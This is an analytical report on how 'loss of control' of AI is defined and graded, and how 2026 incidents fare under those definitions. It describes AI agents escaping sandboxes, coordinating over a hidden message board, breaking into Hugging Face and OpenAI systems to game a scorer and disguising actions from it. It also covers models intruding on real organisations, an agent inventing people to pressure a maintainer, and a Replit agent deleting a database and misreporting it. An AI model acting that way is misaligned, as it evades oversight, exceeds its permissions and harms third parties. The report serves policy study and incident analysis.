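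The panel had newer evidence that could have justified a more worried tone, but it discusses that evidence as a matter of cyberattack and defence and doesn't apply it to loss of control. Its figures run to May 2026, about five months later than the February report's. By then Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test in which agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best score had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. Skill at hacking would make it easier for a system to escape and harder for its operators to remove it. The main sources for the panel's claims about control, from the corrigibility paper to the survey of deception, are from 2025 or earlier.

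The missing threshold explains more of the difference. The February finding and the July warning may both be true if no system in mid-2026 could have escaped permanently, but firms were losing control of agents for an hour at a time more and more often. The two groups also answered different questions. The February group assessed what current systems could do, while the July group mostly considered whether anyone knew how to keep future ones under control.

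Space probably matters more than audience, since both reports are for policymakers and writers tend to drop qualifications when they have less room. Loss of control had its own chapter in the February report, but the panel gave it one paragraph and a few scattered mentions because the panel also had to cover farming, child safety and the world's 7,000 languages.

The co-chairs went further than the report. In the UN announcement, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The report says that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions, which covers failures as minor as paying an invoice a day late.

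### One chair and many shared sources

Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the panel, so the two reports don't independently confirm each other. There are smaller connections too. The panel cites a 2026 paper by Liming Zhu and Qinghua Lu to support its statement that checking whether AI works as intended remains an open challenge. Lu is a member of the panel, and Zhu was Australia's representative on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't make the statement wrong.

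A made-up example shows how much such overlap could matter. Suppose an assessment would find methods of control inadequate 90% of the time if they really were, and 30% of the time if they weren't. Someone who started out undecided, at 50%, should move to 75% after one such finding and to 90% after two independent ones. But suppose there is an even chance that the second group simply adopted the first group's finding. The odds after both findings are then

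$$\frac{0.9}{0.3}\times\frac{0.5+0.5\times0.9}{0.5+0.5\times0.3}\approx4.4$$

to one, or about 81%. The second assessment still adds something, though less than half of what it would have added if it were independent.

The panel's main contribution is that 39 other people, most of whom don't work on loss of control, had the chance to object. Ressa told reporters that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation. If so, it is odd that the sentence on growing risk has no reference. The panel hasn't published its deliberations, so readers can't know how much the members debated that sentence, if at all.

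*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) raises concerns about the panel's independence from governments and industry. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, and Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether states can filter the AI panel's work in a similar way. The panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

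The panel has some protection for its independence. Its members have promised not to take instructions from governments, and it states that it had full discretion over the report's content. The staff who helped with the drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance. These rules are reasonable, but outsiders have to trust that everyone followed them. Publishing the members' interests would help and would take little effort.

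### Reactions since July

Secretary-General Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. News reports described the findings on control differently. *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story published in The Standard, mentioned "few methods" for controlling highly autonomous systems, which is close to the governance chapter's wording. *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, went further and listed loss of control among the dangers that AI "is also creating", along with crime and online abuse. The UN report does not define loss of control, so it is hard to say that this was wrong.

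Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms existing systems cause, and that these priorities match the research interests of its most prominent members. This seems exaggerated with respect to loss of control, which the panel mentions only five times in nearly 60 pages. It devotes far more space to languages, elections and children. Their complaint that the panel never explains how it chose and ranked its topics is fair.

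Their criticism that the panel neglected existing rules is stronger. The report cites the EU's AI Act but not the Code of Practice, whose definition of loss of control had been available for almost a year. The panel could have adopted that definition or explained why it did not.

Individual governments' views are harder to establish. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the General Assembly held an informal briefing on the panel on 19 June, before the report came out. Member states received the findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. No detailed government response to the passages on control seems to have become public by early October.

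The panel can publish thematic briefs between its annual reports, but it doesn't seem to have published any yet. Suggested topics include the environment, child safety, regulation, space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The list is open-ended, so a brief on loss of control is still possible.

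## Scales that grade loss of control

The UN panel set no threshold for loss of control, and the documents that do set one place it at different points. Several research groups have tried to avoid this problem by grading events according to severity. A scale can include both a pause button that fails for ten minutes and an agent that escapes for good, but give them different grades.

### Apollo Research's three grades

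The most detailed scale comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) first looked for a shared definition and didn't find one. Some writers require a machine more intelligent than people, while others require only a "sufficiently capable" one. Some are concerned with losing control and others with losing oversight, and they disagree about whether the loss could be reversed. Other industries didn't supply a shared definition either, since loss of control can mean a skid in the car industry, a departure from the flight path in aviation, and either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source in the nuclear industry.

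Stix and colleagues therefore looked for scenarios in 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including those in the EU Code and the January 2025 International AI Safety Report. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. For half of these, they found an existing estimate for the same or a similar disaster, and they made their own rough estimates for the rest.

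Loss-of-control scenarios can be compared by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the system from doing more and by stopping whatever it has already set off. For example, if an AI system released a virus, switching off the system would prevent it from doing more but would not stop the virus from spreading.

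The lowest grade is Deviation, for events that cause some harm but are easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion. In one example, a user told OpenAI's Operator agent just to find the cheapest option, and it bought the item without asking. In another, a Replit coding agent deleted an entire database despite instructions not to change anything.

Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The example is a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports can barely operate. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

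Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. Of the 12 concrete scenarios, eight were Bounded and four were Strict.

None was a Deviation, and Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations aren't loss of control. This is slightly confusing because they introduce Deviation as one of three degrees of it. In practice, their scale has two grades of loss of control, and Deviation covers everything below them. The invoice agent that copied itself to a second server would be a Deviation unless the firm had a very large amount of money to lose.

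### The line at $1.4 billion

The threshold comes from a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies listed the threats that could become national events. For a cyberattack on data, they required losses of at least $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. But for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, they required only $100 million. If an AI system shut down a regional power grid and caused $500 million in direct losses, the event would be far above the agencies' threshold for a cyberattack on physical infrastructure, but would count only as a Deviation under the Playbook.

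The review by Stix and colleagues is good evidence of which scenarios people write about, but it does little to establish what "loss of control" should mean. They think the literature supports their threshold because no concrete scenario fell below it. However, the least expensive of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so a threshold of $2 million or $20 billion would have separated them from everyday mishaps equally well. People who write about the future dangers of AI also have little reason to describe a small accident in detail. The review could only use scenarios with a cost estimate, which excluded 28 of the 40. Stix and colleagues also left out gradual disempowerment because its outcome was too uncertain for their method.

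There is another problem with the graph on which they plot the scenarios. They convert dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5\times10^{14})}$$

Stix and colleagues set the top of the scale, a score of 100, at a cost of $550 trillion. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. The scenarios included little information about persistence, so they used the same cost estimate to score both severity and persistence. Each scenario therefore has the same score on both axes of the graph.

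The existing definitions disagree most about cases that are severe or persistent but not both. A harmless program that nobody can remove from the internet is persistent but not severe. An agent that destroys $5 billion worth of records in a minute and then stops when told to causes severe harm, but people never lost the ability to stop it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy and suggest further research on cases like these.

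### Drifting into vulnerability

The Playbook also argues that society could be heading for a state of vulnerability, which Stix and colleagues define as one in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control once something sets it off. People might create this state by gradually giving better systems more access and more important work, because they benefit from doing so and their competitors are doing the same. Or a system might bypass its restrictions and gain the access on its own.

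Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction would trigger the loss of control. This could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error unrelated to the system's goals. Their example of the latter is "SolidGoldMagikarp", an odd word that hardly ever appeared in the training of two early OpenAI models. When users asked what it referred to, a model explained the word "distribute" instead. Even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could rule out such errors. Stix and colleagues conclude that every deployment would risk a loss of control, and that society would probably face one eventually.

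The conclusion depends on how the odds change over time. If the chance of a disastrous malfunction stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. If it started at 1% and halved every year as safeguards improved, the chance of one ever happening would be about 2%. Stix and colleagues give reasons to expect the danger to grow, such as improving capabilities and commercial pressure, but they don't estimate whether safeguards would improve faster.

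Stix and colleagues also move rather quickly from malfunctions in general to malfunctions that cause a catastrophe. Some errors are practically certain, but an error such as explaining the wrong word doesn't cause a catastrophe. And since they allow for a loss of control that is "suspended", meaning that it will happen but hasn't yet, a long period without trouble can't count against their theory. Their argument is better read as a case for caution than as a forecast, and they invoke the precautionary principle at the crucial step.

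### Limiting context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting three things that governments and companies can already control. This advice doesn't depend on the forecast or on knowing which capabilities are dangerous.

One factor is the deployment context, which combines the setting with the task. Within the military, a system that transcribes old documents is in a far less dangerous context than one that helps choose targets. The paper identifies critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings, and it would rule out giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

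The other two are affordances and permissions. Affordances are a system's tools and channels, roughly what the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls access. For each affordance, a deployer should ask whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it. An agent that pays invoices needs a connection to the bank, but not the ability to open accounts with a cloud provider. Permissions should follow the principle of least privilege, a standard computer security rule that gives users only the access their work requires.

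These limits might have kept the invoice agent off its second server, but Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to weaken them. More capable systems might also persuade people to grant them extra access.

The Playbook's agreement with the 2026 International AI Safety Report is not independent confirmation, because Stix helped write the report and it drew on her work. Sören Mindermann, another contributor to the report, also gave feedback on the Playbook.

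### Emergencies and warning signs

Emergency planners need a definition of loss of control that they can use before they know how an event will end. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, defines it as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the consequences need only be potentially catastrophic, planners can apply the definition before a catastrophe happens.

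The weakness is that a cautious official could classify almost any failure of oversight as potentially catastrophic. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria for detection, and that developers write and practise escalation procedures.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, offers a set of levels for grading loss of control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts decide which signs to look for, called indicators, and then collect documented cases of them, called indications. IST's seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation,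 unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

The levels run from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any indications, even in research. At level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 2, there are isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies converge on the same indicator. Level 3 involves consistent patterns across different deployments, and level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work, and there is large-scale harm.

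These levels mostly describe how evidence is accumulating worldwide, while the Playbook's grades describe how bad a particular event is. The levels are more useful as a warning because they can rise long before a disaster. But there is no rule for when old evidence stops counting, so experiments from 2024 apparently prevent the world from ever returning to level 0.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) starts from the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report and separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. It divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, where a system works against people, and accidental ones, which include gradual disempowerment. It then assigns responses to three classes of severity. For an adversarial system, the responses range from closer monitoring and isolation in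 Class 0 to shutting down power supplies in Class 2.

His distinction between adversarial and accidental cases is sensible because an opponent adapts to the response. An automatic circuit breaker like those stock exchanges use may end a runaway interaction between trading agents, but a system acting to avoid shutdown could leave dormant copies of itself that restart when the power returns.

### When the model isn't what failed

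These proposals grade outcomes, evidence or responses. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how control fails. Richard Mallah of the Centre for AI Risk Management and Alignment originally asked about levels of loss of control, but the paper mostly catalogues its causes.

Nancy Leveson developed their method in safety engineering for complex systems in which accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. It treats safety as keeping the whole system within set limits. A controller gives instructions to a controlled process through an actuator, and a sensor reports back to the controller. In the firm with the invoice agent, the clerk is the controller, the pause button is the actuator, the agent and the bank account are the controlled process, and the payment log is the sensor.

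Control can then fail in four ways. The clerk may not press pause when she should, or may press it when she shouldn't, stopping a payment that keeps the electricity on. She may press it too late, or release it too soon. The analyst identifies these failures first, then asks what could cause them. The agent may have faulty goals, but the log may instead be an hour behind, or the clerk may underestimate what the agent can do. Or she may know it should stop, but her manager won't allow it because nobody else can pay the suppliers.

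That last case is one of Barrett and colleagues' loss scenarios, and it covers much of what other writers call passive loss of control. They also describe how control weakens before anything goes wrong. For example, a firm that has had no accidents may drop a safety check, and its staff may rely on an outdated idea of how the system works. Several such weaknesses can build up until an ordinary event exposes them all. Addressing only the triggering event would leave these weaknesses in place, so Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and checks whenever the system changes.

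The analysis covers only a human's control of a system that contains AI during normal operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents, systems that improve themselves, and malicious people, and it does not try to solve alignment. If a future system were uncontrollable, no arrangement of controllers and sensors would help, though Barrett and colleagues point out that discovering this through analysis would be a good reason not to build the system.

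One of them, Sean Fillingham, later helped apply similar methods to AI companies' own use of coding agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control in this setting partly by time. People have lost control if they can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. A monitor that raises the alarm after 30 minutes may be adequate for an agent that makes one change a day, but an agent that made a payment every 20 seconds would have made 90 payments by then.

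Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they can't say what happens inside any particular company. They found that the documents gave someone authority to expand an agent's use before an audit but gave nobody matching authority to reduce it, a gap that testing the model alone wouldn't have revealed.

### What each proposal measures

The last column applies each proposal to the invoice agent, assuming that technicians found both copies within a day and the firm lost £20,000.

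| Proposal | What it measures | Grades | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Severity and persistence of an outcome, both estimated from its cost | Deviation, Bounded, Strict | Deviation, so not loss of control |
| Somani and colleagues | Whether oversight has failed in a way that could be catastrophic | None | Probably not, unless the agent could have spread further |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | How far warning signs have spread and combined | Levels 0 to 5 | An isolated incident, which fits level 2 |
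| Gruetzemacher | How hard recovery is, and what response it requires | Costly or impossible, then Classes 0 to 2 | Below the scale, because recovery was cheap |
| Barrett and colleagues | Where a control structure can fail | None | A pause button that reached only one copy |

### Would two assessors agree?

A scale is of little use if the grade depends on who assigns it. There seems to be no published trial in which people independently graded the same loss of control events, but the criteria suggest where assessors would disagree.

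The Replit case is a good test of the IST levels because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it in detail. After deleting the database, the agent created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the deletion couldn't be undone. They count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. An assessor could place the case at level 2 as an isolated incident, at level 3 because the same system showed two or more indicators, or at level 4, whose criteria include three indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The criteria join several conditions with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear whether one is enough or all must hold. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level the world has reached.

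The assessors might not even agree on the indicators. An assessor persuaded by the comparison with talking apes might say that the agent filled a gap with plausible data, as language models often do, and did not hide anything in a meaningful sense.

Assessors would probably agree more on the Playbook's grades, at least at the extremes, because an unwanted purchase is easy to tell from the end of humanity. Near the boundary between two grades, the result would depend on whether an assessor counted only direct losses or also the business that customers lost while a service was down. An event that did little damage but was very hard to stop would also be difficult to grade, because it meets one half of the definition of Deviation and fails the other. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries are meant to be exact.

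Agreement about minor events shouldn't impress anyone much. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* offers a useful comparison from self-driving cars. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), analysts used their own judgement to grade incidents by severity, and 96% ended up as Negligible or Minor. If two assessors each put a random 96% of incidents in those bottom grades, they would agree about 92% of the time on whether an incident was more serious than that, without looking at a single report:

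$$0.96^2+0.04^2\approx0.92$$

Systems-safety analysis has a similar difficulty. Carlucci and colleagues concede that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They see this as normal for such methods, which let others inspect an analyst's judgements but don't remove the need for them. An engineer looking for weak points can accept this variation, but it is a bigger problem for a regulator who has to treat two companies equally.

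### Does counting small failures dilute the term?

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who calls loss of control "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, the term covers both a chatbot that bypasses one of its restrictions and a superintelligent agent that seizes resources worldwide. Stix and colleagues worry that using the term for small events will cause false alarms, which will then lead people to dismiss serious cases too.

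The IST report gives some support to this worry. Its list of observed indications includes a study of more than 7,700 files of AI-generated code, about 12% of which had security vulnerabilities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralisation, reasoning that the models learned to complete code but not to make it secure. But human programmers also write insecure code, and the International AI Safety Report of 2026 treats faulty code as a reliability problem. If faulty code counts as a sign of losing control, almost any software fault could count as one.

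Leaving out small events also has a drawback. No AI incident had reached the Playbook's threshold when Stix and colleagues wrote, so under their definition there had been no losses of control, and the count would have stayed at zero however often agents ignored instructions to stop. They accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, and they list which ones as a research question. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the Replit deletion an indication of the risk, not a full loss of control. The two groups label the same event differently but mostly agree that someone should record it.

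"Loss of control" seems best reserved for cases in which people tried to stop or correct a system and couldn't, with how long the failure lasted and how much harm it did recorded separately. A ten-minute failure would then count but be distinguishable from a permanent one, and insecure code wouldn't count. Passive cases would need their own test, such as whether a hospital can run a ward for a day without its software.

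Such records would require better data than researchers now collect. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways an agent's attempt at a task can end: it completes the task, stops safely or escapes its limits. A third of the evaluations it examined put safe stops in the same category as results that broke the rules or went beyond the task, so an assessor can't tell from their data whether an agent stopped safely or escaped its limits.

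## The AI agent incidents of 2026 tested against the definitions

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped their limits at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Two detailed accounts of the attack came out on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

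### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to use it to retrieve a hidden code, or "flag". OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

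Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests, and agents given one of these tended to look for another way to score. On 8 July, some of them found that they could leave messages for each other on a server meant to supply them with software. By 13 July, according to METR, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

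Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used this message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. About 700 agents took part in total.

The agents reached the public internet on 8 July and Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access in several of the company's computer clusters. They ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Nobody seems to have been hurt.

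The agents also attacked OpenAI, and on 19 July some of them gained administrator-level access to part of its research infrastructure. In a separate test the same day, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the software server.

### Noticing and stopping it

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, which didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, asked Hugging Face as a customer whether its data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's staff received an alert about unusual activity, and on 20 July they connected it with Hugging Face.

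OpenAI's staff then removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and closed 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. They later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

Most of the attack on Hugging Face ended before these efforts could stop it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face later locked out the remaining agents.

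OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents using the software server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator access to it. The company took the server offline, installed a fresh one, closed the weakness the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The new agents had a message board running within about a day.

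### What the agents were after

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored.

METR's account explains more of the behaviour. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had inferred from a published paper about the test that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about this scorer. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

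In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents hadn't known they were hacking. Records that METR later read contradict this. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. They expected the attack to help the group cheat, and METR also found a general inclination to help their "peers". To get information for the others, some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances. This doesn't fit the idea that each agent was only maximising its own score, but OpenAI had trained its models to work together, and that cooperation may have carried over.

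At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records METR examined, or about 7%, contain actions that the agents disguised. All the disguises METR found were small trials. The agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people, which is somewhat reassuring. But a trick that hides an action from a scorer would also hide it from a person reading the same record. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two organizations mean different records.

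METR's conclusions about motive are provisional. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, and most of the records were too long for anyone to read in that time, so AI agents did much of the reading. The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR noticed no lies but isn't confident it would have noticed them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

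On either account, the agents took control of computers because it helped them get a good score, which makes them much more like Russell's coffee robot than like machines that pursue freedom for its own sake.

### Intrusions at Anthropic and a test in Britain

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes six runs in which its models broke into the real systems of three organisations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access.

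Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the runs, all against the same company. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But the earliest dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

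Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. This is fair for part of what happened, but Opus 4.7 eventually identified the system as real in all four of its runs, and this never led it to stop. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. This is the reverse of evaluation awareness, since the model mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse as a result.

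Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system after its own attempts to abort failed. The newspaper also reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which isn't in Anthropic's July account.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In 10 runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

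Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which is 21% of the 43 runs with that model. The other used GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 runs. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent, as some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. AISI's security team noticed odd network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and had the situation under control within about an hour.

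### The pauses and later disclosures

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some training of models meant for release. In late September it paused training on its most capable models, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts as the second pause since July. He cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and also temporarily halted some training.

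The pauses show that OpenAI could still stop its models when it decided to, which matters for any definition that includes shutting a model down, but not that it always knew when to stop them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports on cases that became public in October and involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

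California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training meant to make models resist hidden instructions, but isn't sure.

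### Four verdicts on one attack

| Definition | Is the attack a loss of control? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | No | People regained control, and doing so wasn't extremely costly |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | People couldn't reliably direct the models, though they could shut them down |
| California's SB 53 | Not as a reportable incident | Nobody died or suffered bodily injury |
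| Apollo Research's grades | No, only a Deviation | There is no sign of losses near $1.4 billion |

The February report's definition also requires that the agents were outside anyone's control. This is harder to judge than the cost, because Bengio and colleagues define control as an ability, and OpenAI could have ended the test at any moment but didn't know that it needed to. The Singapore Consensus includes monitoring in its definition of control, and under that definition the agents were clearly out of control for days.

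OpenAI had to rebuild a computer cluster and lock away a family of models, which is expensive for most organisations but presumably not what "extremely costly" means. The incidents also don't meet the executive summary's wording, "no clear path to regaining control", because both companies found a path fairly quickly once they started looking.

Under the EU Code, whether the attack counts as loss of control depends on whether it is enough for humans to lose one of three abilities: to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The agents were told to use only the intended weakness, but hundreds of them worked for days on getting around this restriction, so it would be odd to say they were reliably directed. However, the Code defines loss of control as a risk for companies to assess, so no official has to decide whether a particular event qualifies. For reporting purposes, the attack looks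 more like a serious cybersecurity breach.

SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developer might still apply, since ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to provoke deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to deceive a scorer rather than their developer, and that their actions did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. According to CBS News, the lawsuit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires a death or an injury.

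Apollo's grade fits the damage the attack caused better than it fits the attack's persistence. Stix and colleagues describe deviations as easy to contain, but OpenAI tried to contain this one in early July and failed. OpenAI replaced the server and closed the weakness, and new agents found other ways to do the same things. If loss of control means that people tried to correct a system and couldn't, the failed clean-up is better evidence of it than the attack, because OpenAI wasn't trying to stop the agents during the attack.

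Incident counts depend just as much on the definition. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 340 incidents, whereas no known event reaches Apollo's threshold. Publicity may have raised the figure, because the centre tracks reported incidents, but it had already recorded a peak of 10.5 a day in March, well before the attack.

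### Early evidence or poor containment?

Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, calls the incidents "significant loss of control events" and points out that OpenAI lost a large part of its computing infrastructure to the agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she argues that the attack is a major warning shot and might be the last one. OpenAI has also called it a warning shot.

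Others blame the people who ran the tests. Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

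OpenAI's technical report also attributes much of what happened to the circumstances, but describes them as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide. The impossible tasks clearly mattered, since the 22% of tasks that had never been solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

But OpenAI's analysis of the model's training makes the attack look less like a freak event. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. In one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system became more common over time, and some earned rewards. OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much about alignment as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

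OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. If the July agents had run that way, there might have been seven attackers instead of 700, and they might never have found each other among tens of thousands of agents. This is a good reason not to assume that ordinary users face the same risk. The finding is less reassuring about AI companies, because they will keep testing and training new models without those protections.

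The attack seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because it damaged another company, drew in outside investigators and led to a lawsuit. Pinsent Masons mentions that some commentators suspected it was one.

The two explanations are more compatible than the argument suggests. The February report gives capability, propensity and environment as the three conditions for a loss of control. A badly secured test supplies the environment, so it is one of the causes and doesn't show that something else happened. It is more useful to ask what each incident shows about capability and propensity, because the models will keep both in better-secured environments.

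The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence of capability. The February report found that agents lost track of their progress and failed on long tasks, but five months later hundreds of agents kept up a joint project for days and defeated security measures at two companies. The attack is weaker evidence of propensity, because the agents had hacking tasks, no filters and often no honest way to succeed. Anthropic's cases show less about capability, since its models reached the internet through a connection that was already open. AISI's cases are the most worrying for deception, because some of its agents tried to deceive real people even when they had the information to solve the task properly.

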